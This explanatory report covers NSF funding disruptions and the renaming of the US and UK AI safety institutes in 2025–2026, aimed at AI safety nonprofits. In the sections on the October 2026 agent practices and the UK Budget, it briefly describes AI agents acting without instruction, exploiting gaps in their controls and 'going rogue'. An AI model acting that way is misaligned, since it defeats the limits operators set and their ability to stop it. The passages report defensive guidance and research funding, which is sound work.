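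The explanation is plausible, but the amounts don't match well. Spread evenly over six years, $1.5 billion comes to $250 million a year, a quarter of the $1 billion that NSF was rumoured to be withholding. FedScoop's *NSF offers $1.5 billion in foundational research funding* describes X-Labs as a ten-year programme, which would lower the yearly amount to $150 million. X-Labs could account for $1 billion in 2026 only if NSF committed most of the programme's money at the start. Otherwise, either NSF withheld some money for another purpose or the rumoured figure was too high.

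Committing a grant's full budget at the start also reduces the number of ordinary grants NSF can make that year. With $9 million, NSF could start 30 three-year continuing grants by paying each one its first $300,000, but only ten if it paid for all three years at once. Any shift towards paying up front would therefore have cut new awards further in 2026, although the winners would have more security because NSF would not need to find money for their later years, and NSF would have fewer old commitments to meet in those years.

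NSF plans to fund X-Labs under other transaction authority, which allows agreements that are neither standard grants nor cooperative agreements. Independent teams can compete, so an AI safety nonprofit might qualify, but the first topics are quantum systems and new sensing and imaging instruments, some of them using AI. The protections in ordinary grants may not apply, so a winner would also need to read the termination terms closely.

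In August NSF offered another $1.5 billion, separate from the $1.5 billion for X-Labs, through a dozen new funding calls for basic research, including computing. An NSF spokesperson told FedScoop that the new calls depend on Congress providing the money.

### Universities that NSF put on hold

On 9 April 2026 NSF's award office marked Duke, Harvard, Princeton and Yale in its database with the note "Future Awards to Organization on Hold". Garisto found 33 stalled proposals from the four universities and their collaborators, which had waited 91 days on average, compared with the office's normal time of about ten. Together the universities had won 218 new NSF grants in 2024, but by late May they had received only 13 in fiscal year 2026.

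NSF would not explain the holds, and the White House denied that the administration was acting against the four universities. Agency staff told *Nature* that NSF normally uses such a hold only in extreme cases, such as when a university closes or fails an audit. About 85% of the stalled proposals were in mathematics, physical sciences and engineering. Several were on quantum information science, so working in a field the administration has made a priority did not protect these researchers. NSF removed the note for Duke, Harvard and Yale on 28 May, after *Nature* asked about it, and released a few of the grants.

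At a hearing in June, George Whitesides, the Democrat who later challenged the White House over the cancellation messages, suggested another explanation for the general slowdown, that political appointees at the White House science office were now approving NSF's grants. The science office's director denied any such role the following month. The ten-day average at the award office is some evidence against political delays at that last stage. It does not rule out interference before proposals reached the award office, but the late budgets would explain much of the delay without it.

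### A dismissed board and a few new terminations

In April 2026 the administration dismissed every member of the National Science Board, which oversees NSF and approves some of its funding decisions. In January Congress had given the board $5.1 million for the year, rejecting the president's request for less. NSF had also lacked a Senate-confirmed director since April 2025. When NSF announced X-Labs in May, the agency no longer had an independent body whose members could publicly ask where the money would come from.

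Outright cancellations remained rare. Ross counted 19 disruptions in April and May 2026, apparently the 18 Berkeley suspensions and one termination. The terminated grant seems to have dealt with diversity, so the administration had not dropped its objections from the year before. Still, 19 is far fewer than the 1,752 grants on NSF's list in May 2025. A nonprofit that judged its risk by terminations would have thought the danger had mostly passed, even though its chances of winning a new grant were falling sharply.

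### What Congress can and cannot compel

Congress can set an agency's total budget and divide it into accounts. NSF has six accounts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*, and it cannot simply spend its research money on buildings. Congress can also forbid an action in the text of a law. Its ban on OMB's grant rule worked, as OMB's target date of 1 October passed without a final rule.

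The 5% limit on cuts to directorates was weaker because Congress put it in the accompanying statement, which generally does not bind agencies as a law does. Agencies usually follow such directions anyway, since they have to ask the same committees for money the next year, but NSF appears to have ignored this one. The 30% cut proves little because it fell on a unit that is only part of a directorate. Biology's loss of $200 million is clearer evidence, since it would be within 5% only if biology had a budget of at least $4 billion, about half of what all eight directorates share. To comply, NSF would have had to restore most of that money before the end of September.

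Congress also struggles to make an administration spend money it does not want to spend. Trump's officials declined to use $234 million in emergency funds that Congress had given NSF for building research facilities in 2025 (AIP's *FY2026 National Science Foundation* (2026)). That was NSF's entire construction account for the year, according to COSSA's figures. Democrats also want to restrict pocket rescissions, in which a president asks Congress to cancel money so late in the fiscal year that it expires before Congress can respond. DeLauro and Patty Murray, who is due to lead the Senate Appropriations Committee, consider the practice illegal.

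The administration can also challenge a programme that Congress has funded. In August 2026 the Justice Department told NSF that three of its STEM education programmes were unconstitutional because they take race and ethnicity into account. NSF's own lawyer had asked for the review, partly to find out whether the agency could move the money elsewhere.

Congress could write tighter instructions into law, such as minimum funding for each directorate or a deadline for NSF to give its units their budgets. It still could not choose the winning proposals or make a programme officer recommend one. The president could also veto the bill.

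### What this means for an applicant

The appropriation fell by 3%, but a nonprofit's chances of winning a grant could have fallen by much more. NSF's forecast for fiscal year 2024 implied a success rate of about 28%. The Senate committee's estimate of nearly 10,000 awards for 2026 would mean a rate of about 21% if the number of proposals stayed the same. If awards had stayed at 30% of the normal pace all year, the rate would have been about 8%.

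For a $900,000 proposal, a 28% chance of funding is worth about $250,000 on average and an 8% chance about $75,000, though the proposal takes just as many weeks to write. The 8% is a pessimistic case, because NSF may have caught up over the summer and rates differ between programmes. Still, a nonprofit should plan around a programme's recent number of awards and ask the programme officer whether the unit's budget has been set.

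The next budget may not be as stable. Trump has again asked Congress to cut NSF's research funding by more than half, this time for 2027. In May, a House committee considered a bill that would give NSF $7 billion, a 20% cut, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026). Even if Congress rejects these cuts again, a year of stopgap funding would leave programme officers unsure of their budgets for months, and some would probably wait before recommending new awards.

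## What changed when the US AI Safety Institute was renamed?

The US AI Safety Institute kept testing AI models and kept its $10 million a year through two name changes. In June 2025 the Commerce Department removed "safety" from its name and gave it new duties related to foreign AI. By November 2026 it had no permanent director, and the administration had reportedly stopped it from publishing its AI model assessments. Nonprofits could gain contacts and some influence over its guidance, but it was never a significant source of income for them.

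### One office with three names

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, under President Biden. It placed the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's agency for measurement and technical standards. The institute could publish guidance and test models if their developers agreed, but it could not order a company to do anything.

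On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The complaint was odd because the institute's standards were voluntary, and Lutnick gave no example of anyone it had censored.

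The next change began with an executive order dated 29 September, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" wherever the law permits, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. By the next day NIST had reworded its general page on AI, which was first posted in 2017 and is now titled *Super intelligence*. The office had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by 12 October, when CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* appeared, so it most likely changed its name in the two weeks after the order.

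The order makes little immediate difference to anyone who holds an award. Agencies do not have to alter existing contracts or grants, and "super intelligence" has the same legal meaning that "artificial intelligence" had, which covers ordinary machine-learning systems as well as the most advanced ones. But Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had 60 days (until 28 November) to propose a new definition for Congress to adopt. Some grant programmes rely on the existing definition (Mondaq, *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*), so a narrower one could change which projects qualify. Agencies will probably also use the new term in their calls for proposals, so a nonprofit that searches funding databases only for "artificial intelligence" could miss some of them.

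### What happened to the office's duties

The Commerce Department gave the office six tasks in June 2025. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six, with "SI" in place of "AI" and only small edits otherwise. The substantive change in mandate therefore came in 2025, since the 2026 change was almost entirely to the wording.

| Subject | AI Safety Institute, 2023–2025 | CAISI and CAISSI, since June 2025 |
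|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | Testing with other agencies for cyber, biological, chemical, nuclear and military risks | Testing for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
| AI companies | Voluntary testing agreements | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators |
| Guidance | Guidelines on safety and misuse | Best practices and voluntary standards, mainly on security |
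| Foreign AI | No separate task | Assessing rivals' models, how widely people use them, and whether they contain hidden malicious behaviour |
| Other governments | Building a network of national safety institutes | Guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of US technology abroad |

The institute kept its testing of cyber, biological and chemical risks, the part of its work that many AI safety nonprofits cared about most, but public safety is no longer a stated purpose. In November 2024 Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, called the work "a public safety and national security imperative", according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Only national security appears in the renamed institute's six tasks. The change matters for harms to ordinary users, such as dangerous medical advice from a chatbot, because they rarely threaten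 the country as a whole.

The word "demonstrable" could narrow the work further. Researchers can already demonstrate that a model helps someone write malicious code, but it is harder to demonstrate in advance that a future model might deceive the people supervising it. The words "such as" leave the office free to study risks like this, but it would have to justify the choice to political superiors who had just removed "safety" from its name.

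The duty to guard against foreign regulation can conflict with the office's job of testing models. If the office found a serious flaw in an American model, European regulators could cite the finding to justify stricter rules, which the office is supposed to resist. This gives the office a reason to keep quiet about such flaws, though nobody has shown that it has changed a test result.

### What carried on after 2025

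The office's daily work seems to have gone on much as before. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, cites two people familiar with the office who said it was still testing advanced models and doing research. Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions, was still its head of AI safety, even though the office had dropped "safety" from its name. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, the large donor to AI safety work, so the outlet has some reason to want a stronger office, but not to exaggerate how well the office was doing.

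The office also kept its partners. It still chairs a taskforce on testing AI for national security, which it started in November 2024 with the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than 10 agencies. The institute tested models jointly with its British counterpart under Biden, and NIST lists another joint exercise by the two offices under their new names. The office agreed to evaluate models for the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the rest of the government, so a poor result could affect which models agencies buy.

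Under its new duty to assess foreign models, the office also evaluated several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025 and another, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026.

Perhaps the best evidence that safety work survived the renaming is the ten voluntary practices that the office published on 16 October 2026 with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The practices are for organisations that train or test AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* quotes their central definition, under which an "SI control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator has set. Actions that an attacker tricked the agent into taking do not count, because the definition is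 meant for cases in which the agent itself departed from its task.

The agencies advise developers to expect agents to find and exploit gaps in their controls, to build ways of stopping an agent quickly, and to assess the risks before starting a training run. AI safety researchers have worried for years about systems escaping human control. The office now gives federal advice on that problem, though its name no longer includes "safety" and it calls the problem an "incident".

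### Directors and the White House

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, became the office's director. The White House removed him four days later. It did so after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report described in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards the company.

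Burns lost the job because he had worked at Anthropic, and no one seems to have accused him of doing it badly. Many people in AI safety have worked there or collaborated with its staff, so a nonprofit seeking a federal award could plausibly face suspicion for the same reason.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had been an Energy Department official in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that, according to a Commerce official, everyone had understood from the start that Fall's appointment was temporary. If so, his departure was less disruptive than it looked, but the office still had no permanent director in early November.

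The White House also became more involved in running the office. Around April, Lutnick invited Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to help run it. In October, the administration was planning to move three of the office's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to those two men, according to a report by The Information that CNA summarised. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the move was needed. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) cites two anonymous former officials who said the office's staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House.

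Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that the office could gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president. Events in 2026 lend some support to the second view. The office appears to have tested one of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, days before the administration put export controls on both, and Fall was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities. According to Transformer, the decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, and the test results counted for little. The office had kept some distance from politics, and officials with the power to act largely ignored it.

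The office had little formal independence to lose, although the Associated Press calls it "independent". It is part of NIST, a Commerce Department agency, and the White House had already shown in April that it could remove the director within a week.

Other bodies also took over work that the office might have led. In June 2026 Trump put the NSA, CISA and the Treasury in charge of a voluntary scheme for advanced models, and the NSA uses a secret test to decide which models the scheme covers, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. The office has a part in testing under the administration's plans, but it does not run the scheme. In October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* names four leaders, who come from the intelligence services,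 the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, with none from the Commerce Department.

### Did the office stop publishing?

Transformer reported that the administration stopped the office from publishing its model assessments in June 2026. The Associated Press made the broader claim in November that the office had stopped publishing its research. But the office's page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June.

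These accounts are compatible. The title of the GLM-5.2 assessment contains the name CAISI, so the office probably finished it before the renaming, between mid-June and early October. It may have come out in the second half of June, just before the halt, or the halt may have covered only American models. Assessing rivals' systems is one of the office's six tasks, and no American company would have complained about a report on a Chinese competitor.

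The Associated Press's wording is too broad in either case, because the office still issues guidance, including the practices on AI agents it published in October. But outsiders seem to have lost access to the results of its tests on particular models, especially American ones. Members of Congress began asking in August why those reports had stopped.

For an AI safety nonprofit, the government's test results are harder to replace than its guidance. A good nonprofit could write its own advice on supervising AI agents, but very few can test an unreleased model from a leading company. A nonprofit would need the results to check the government's methods or to argue that a model was dangerous.

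The British institute's findings are easier to see than the American office's. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's report on Mythos and Fable both describe several weaknesses that the British testers found, and neither credits the American office with finding any. The Americans may still have found problems and reported them privately, or the companies may not have had permission to credit the office. But Congress and the public can't judge the value of tests they never hear about.

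In May 2026 the Commerce Department also removed a section of its website describing agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, without explaining why. The agreements may well have continued, since the sources who spoke to Transformer in July said testing was still going on.

### A flat budget and a loan

Congress gives the office $10 million a year, the same as the institute's first budget according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an unsigned online reference page. In 2026 the office also had half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects across the government. This brought its total for the year to about $15 million.

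The loan explains why comparisons with the British institute vary. The Associated Press puts the American budget at about an eighth of the British one, while Transformer writes that the British institute has almost six times as much:

- without the loan: 8 × $10 million = $80 million
- with this year's half of the loan: 6 × $15 million = $90 million, and "almost" six times means somewhat less

The two ratios therefore point to roughly the same British budget. The British institute also has more than three times as many staff.

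Neither renaming cut the office's appropriation, but inflation has reduced what $10 million buys, and the loan is temporary. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the office more money and support. This is not very surprising, because the office can test the company's models but cannot stop it from releasing them.

### Why a law would matter

No statute sets out the office's main responsibilities, so Lutnick could change its name and duties by announcement, and the administration could remove its director and stop its reports without asking Congress. A future president could close it in much the same way. According to Transformer, nobody in the government or at the leading AI companies is legally required to listen to it.

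Two proposals in Congress would give the office a firmer basis. The House science committee worked on one of them, the AI Security and Innovation Act, in late June 2026. The bill would write the office's present role into law and raise its authorised funding to $20 million. Some members wanted closer to $100 million, but a House rule barred the committee from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. Authorisation only permits spending, so appropriators could still provide $10 million.

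The bill also calls for a study of whether to move the office out of NIST. The argument for moving it is that NIST is part of the Commerce Department, whose job of promoting economic growth can conflict with finding faults in a major industry's products. Lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy, Defence or State Department. The Energy Department has national security laboratories and an agreement with AI companies on supercomputing. Moving the office to the Defence Department might bring it more money and authority, but would probably also bring more secrecy, which would make it harder for nonprofits to take part.

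The Great American AI Act, drafted by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, goes further. It would authorise $100 million and move the office out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. The office would license independent organisations to audit AI models. Leading companies would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. By July, nobody had introduced the draft because most Democrats objected to how far it would override state AI laws. The sponsors tried to pass parts of it separately.

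Any bill that has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse when the new Congress begins, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

A law establishing the office would have made the renaming harder and the office's duties clearer, but it would not make the office safe from political interference. NSF has had a founding statute since 1950, and the administration still dismissed its entire board in April 2026. A statute would do more if it included specific instructions, such as a deadline for publishing each assessment or a fixed term for the director.

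Some critics of the administration's AI policy saw little to object to in the 2025 change. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns on technology policy, welcomed the new emphasis on security and model testing. Its president, Brad Carson, wanted lawmakers to give the office enough resources and authority to do its job.

### The consortium

Most outside organisations that worked with the institute did so through the consortium it started in 2024. It grew to more than 280 members, including major AI companies. Members could contribute staff time and work with federal scientists, but NIST did not pay them.

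In March 2025, before the institute was renamed, NIST sent members of its consortium a revised agreement. It removed a request for expertise in AI safety, responsible AI and fairness, and added one for help reducing ideological bias in AI models. Organisations founded to work on safety had to decide whether to sign an agreement that no longer mentioned it.

After that, little seems to have happened for some time. NIST wrote in its FAQ on the consortium that it expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August 2026, which implies that they had largely stopped. On 29 May 2026, almost a year after "safety" was removed from the office's name, NIST also dropped it from the consortium's, which became the NIST AI Consortium. The agency said the change reflected "newly expanded goals", and The National (2026) reported that these include AI innovation and adoption. The consortium also aims to support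 American AI products, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026).

The new working groups differ less from the old ones than the new goals suggest. FedScoop listed six, on subjects including testing, the risks and impacts of AI, the limitations of generative tools, and chemical and biological security. An AI safety nonprofit could contribute to any of these. Existing members did not have to apply again, but new ones had to send a letter of interest. A group numbered eight, on monitoring and containing AI agents, has since joined the list.

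Members of that group commented on the October practices before the agencies published them, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. This is the clearest case of outsiders having some influence through the consortium under its new name. In November, MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reported that NIST still planned to convene the group, so it may have been at an early stage. NIST had also held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants, some from civil society, so a nonprofit did not need to join the consortium to be heard.

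Nonprofits give up staff time for this kind of influence. If a researcher on $150,000 a year spends one day a week on a working group, the nonprofit loses $30,000 of other work a year. During the quiet period before August 2026, members presumably had little to show for the time they had already spent.

### OpenMined, and the question of income

In March 2026 the office signed a research and development agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for analysing data or models that their owners do not want to hand over. The software could help the office test AI systems, since companies are often reluctant to give outside testers full access. The agreement shows that the administration was willing to work with a nonprofit on AI testing under the new name.

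But it is the same type of agreement that consortium members sign, so it brings no money. OpenMined may gain a reputation and a demanding first user, which could help it raise money elsewhere, but it has to pay salaries from another source.

NIST's announcements about the office mention no paid award to an AI safety nonprofit, though the office may have bought services from one under a small contract that NIST might not have announced. The Commerce Department does pay other outside organisations. Nearby announcements include a $500 million award to the technology company SandboxAQ, from a different programme that supports the semiconductor industry.

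The office's size makes large awards unlikely. A tenth of its appropriation would be $1 million a year, enough for one new three-year grant of $900,000 each year if paid up front. Each grant would leave less money for the testers whose skills are the main reason to work with the office. The bill to raise its funding to $20 million would help somewhat, but its supporters mainly want the money for the office's existing work.

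Nonprofits might eventually earn more from auditing. In the October practices, the agencies recommend that organisations training AI agents use independent outside auditors. The practices are voluntary, but if companies followed them, nonprofits that test models could charge the companies for the work. A nonprofit might then come to rely on the firms whose models it was meant to criticise.

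## What changed when the UK AI Safety Institute was renamed?

Outside researchers lost very little when the UK AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Within six months the institute had opened two new grant schemes, the larger of them for research on keeping AI systems under human control. Nobody appears to have reported a grant that it cancelled because of the change. However, its planned annual budget fell from £66 million to £60 million before the government added £120 million in October 2026. By then the institute had also shelved a second round of its largest grant scheme, promised for summer 2026.

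### What the minister announced, and what he ruled out

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, ministers tied the name to dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, and would study, among other subjects, how to stop abusers from making images of child sexual abuse with AI. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

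Ministers ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee. He argued that the new name better described the institute's focus on serious risks and matched what the public expected of such a body, though he cited no evidence of those expectations.

He said work on bias would continue elsewhere in his department. He pointed to the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems, and to work on AI assurance, meaning checks that organisations adopt AI safely. A nonprofit that studies bias would therefore have to look for support from another part of the department.

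Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change". Its chair, Ian Hogarth, agreed that it had focused on security from the start, and Kyle repeated the point in *AI Security Institute* (2025), a written statement to Parliament. The claim that the work won't change may be true of most of it, but it can't be literally true, because Kyle was adding a team and had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country. The best evidence of a wider remit before the change is *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* (2024), guidance for the institute's first grant scheme, which used AI-generated misinformation as its worked example. Misinformation is close to the free speech questions that Kyle set aside four months later.

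The end of the letter was the most relevant part for AI safety nonprofits. Kyle wrote that risks could come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that the country must not ignore this. He cited the International AI Safety Report, an assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The US Commerce Department made no similar commitment when it renamed the American office that June.

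### The critics' warning

The AI Now Institute is a New York research group that studies the social effects of AI. In the institute's response to the announcement, its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), took the link with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards using advanced AI in defence. She argued that such models bring security risks, because attackers can exploit their weaknesses and extract sensitive training data.

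She welcomed the hint that the institute might investigate these risks. She feared that officials would test the models superficially, declare them secure and clear them for use too early. She wanted evaluators independent of industry partnerships.

The institute's record since then does not suggest superficial testing. According to the UK government's *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026), the institute tested Anthropic's Mythos, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic also credit the British testers with finding weaknesses. In October 2026 the institute was evaluating the newest generation of models, after working with their developers and the US government (WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026)). None of this shows how well anyone tests models for military use, which was Khlaaf's main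 concern.

Her point about independence looks stronger now than it did in 2025. The government announced a partnership with Anthropic in the same press release as the new name, though another unit negotiated it. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI have since backed the institute's largest grant fund, so companies whose models it tests now help to pay for research that it selects. OpenAI says that its money does not influence which projects win, and an intermediary, Renaissance Philanthropy, administers the donation, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. That may protect the choice of grantees, but it does less to reduce the risk that officials might hesitate to embarrass a donor. There is no evidence that they have.

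### A budget that dipped before it rose

Mint reported in September 2026 that the institute got £240 million in 2025 and had an annual budget of about £66 million. The £240 million covers four years, not just 2025. It came from the June 2025 spending review, as part of £2 billion for the government's AI plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which the institute belongs to, published the institute's yearly budgets that October. The budget is £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025). The first settlement after the renaming therefore cut the yearly budget by 9%. DSIT said in a footnote that the money was meant to "maintain current operations".

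Inflation would have reduced it further. If prices rose by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy what about £57 million buys in 2026/27. DSIT's total research budget, by contrast, was due to grow faster than prices. The department planned to raise the annual budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which backs high-risk projects, from £184 million to £400 million.

More than a year and a half after the renaming, the government promised the institute an additional £120 million in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), released on 24 October. ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) lists the same sum among the measures in the Budget, which John Healey, the new Chancellor, delivered four days later.

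The Treasury gave no period for the £120 million, although it did for some other items in the same package. The effect on each year depends on how the government spreads the money:

| Financial year | Plan of October 2025 | If the £120m covers four years | If it covers three years from April 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | £66m | £66m | £66m |
| 2026/27 | £60m | £90m | £60m |
| 2027/28 | £60m | £90m | £100m |
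| 2028/29 | £60m | £90m | £100m |
| 2029/30 | £60m | £90m | £100m |

On either assumption the institute would have £360 million over the four years from April 2026, half as much again as DSIT had planned.

DSIT could still change these plans. It described its 2025 figures as a guide and reserved the right to move money between years or away from work that was not delivering. The Treasury tied the new money to the institute's testing and research and to developing technical standards. It did not mention grants, so nonprofits and other outside organisations may not receive any of the £120 million.

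Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the Budget set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, to investigate and respond when AI agents go rogue. If the unit needs outside expertise on controlling agents, it could become another customer for safety nonprofits, alongside the institute.

### Three grant schemes

The institute has run three schemes for outside researchers, and only the oldest began under the old name.

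| Scheme | Money | Size of grant | Known winners | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants (announced May 2024) | £8.5m planned, £4m in the first phase | Up to £200,000 | 20 projects | Closed, with no second phase on the institute's grants page in May |
| Challenge Fund (March 2025) | £5m | £50,000 to £200,000 | Not named on the institute's grants page | Closing date passed in August 2025 |
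| Alignment Project (July 2025) | Over £15m, later over £27m, including partners' money | £50,000 to £1m | 60 projects, at least one led by a safety nonprofit | Closed, with a similar round "unlikely" in 2026 |

**Systemic Safety Grants.** This scheme was for research on protecting the parts of society that are adopting AI, such as hospitals and financial markets, rather than on the models themselves. Michelle Donelan, the Conservative technology secretary, announced it at a summit in Seoul, according to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*. Labour won power two months later and opened the scheme that autumn. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* put the first phase at £4 million for about 20 projects. Later rounds were to offer "more substantial awards", according to *AI Safety Institute*, a notice from C2D3, a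 data science centre at Cambridge.

The AI Security Institute announced the grant winners under its new name, in *Strengthening AI Resilience*. More than 300 applicants competed. Outside reviewers cut the list to 82, a panel assessed those, and the institute chose 20, under 7% of applicants. Nearly all the lead organisations were universities. The Alan Turing Institute, a charity that serves as Britain's national institute for data science and AI, was also funded, but none of the 20 grants seems to have gone to an organisation that works mainly on the risks of advanced AI.

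The Turing project was about disinformation during security incidents and how to reduce the risk of public disorder. A second project, led from Oxford with Canadian partners, covered AI agents and the accuracy of information. Others covered AI risk training for union workers and the ethics of AI in the public sector. In the same year, the US National Science Foundation was cancelling grants on misinformation.

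The British list is weak evidence that the renamed institute would choose the same projects again. Officials had planned to confirm the winners by the end of January 2025, according to DSIT's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, so the institute had probably made most of its choices before Kyle spoke in Munich. The awards do show that the British government, unlike NSF, honoured its earlier decisions, which it had made under the institute's old name.

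The larger rounds had still not taken place in May 2026, when the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page listed the scheme as closed and the 20 projects as still under way. That leaves about £4.5 million of the original £8.5 million unaccounted for. Some of it may have gone into the Challenge Fund, which overlaps with the older scheme, but the institute has not said so.

The institute opened the £5 million Challenge Fund on 5 March 2025, less than three weeks after the renaming. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* presented it as money for work critical to national security. But the priority areas listed in ResearchConnect's *AISI Challenge Fund* were closer to what safety nonprofits already did: safeguards, control, alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and societal resilience. The fund was open to universities and nonprofits in any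 country, whereas the older scheme required the main applicant to be based in the UK.

The official listing, the AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund*, explicitly admitted nonprofits. But the fund's entry in Contracts Finder (2025), the government's database of public contracts, marked it as unsuitable for voluntary, community and social enterprise organisations, so a charity reading that entry could easily have concluded that it was ineligible.

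The payment terms were hard on small organisations. The institute paid monthly in arrears, after receiving reports on agreed milestones, and advanced money only in exceptional cases. A nonprofit spending £15,000 a month on its project would have needed to cover at least the first month from its reserves, and more if an official queried a report.

The deadline for applications was 1 August 2025, but the institute's grants page was still inviting them in May 2026. The page named no winners, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the £5 million reached nonprofits. An organisation interested in the fund should email the institute before writing a proposal.

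**The Alignment Project** is the largest scheme and the one closest to the concerns of AI safety nonprofits. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced it on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million, grants of up to £1 million and up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and several philanthropic funders were among the first partners.

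Soon after dropping "safety" from its institute's name, the government organised a £15 million alignment fund, worth roughly $20 million at about $1.34 to the pound. Open Philanthropy, the field's biggest private donor, had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The comparison somewhat overstates the government's contribution, because partners supplied part of the money and the awards may run for more than one year.

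More partners joined in February 2026, including Microsoft, Australia's AI safety institute and OpenAI, which gave £5.6 million. Total funding passed £27 million, and the institute announced its first 60 awards, averaging about £450,000. The official announcements do not show how much of that total the British government paid.

More than 800 applicants competed and 60 won funding, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. That success rate was about as low as in the Systemic Safety Grants, and far below the roughly 28% that NSF forecast for 2024. But the institute asked only 101 applicants for full proposals, so most of those who lost were turned down before they had done most of the work.

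One of the winners was LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Bengio, who sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. LawZero is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in human-readable language. Expert reviewers and a separate moderation board assessed the proposals, and nothing suggests that Bengio took part in the decision, but a funder that draws its advisers from a small field will keep facing potential conflicts of interest. Another adviser, Buck Shlegeris, also runs a nonprofit, Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems.

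The partners also affect how secure a grant is. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reported that four Canadian projects had won $165,000 each for one year, with a possible second year, through the Canadian institute's research programme. Their funding probably depends more on the Canadian government's priorities than on the British government's, although a British institute leads the fund.

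DSIT expected a second funding round to open in summer 2026 (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*), and the AI Security Institute was still telling applicants so in March (*Our priority research areas*). By mid-August, the institute had written on its *The Alignment Project* site that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026" and that further academic grant programmes would follow. It gave no reason. According to the same page, the first round had awarded over £27 million, the whole of the announced fund, so a second round would have needed new money in a year when the institute's budget had fallen.

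It is unclear whether the promised "academic" programmes will accept independent nonprofits, as the first round did.

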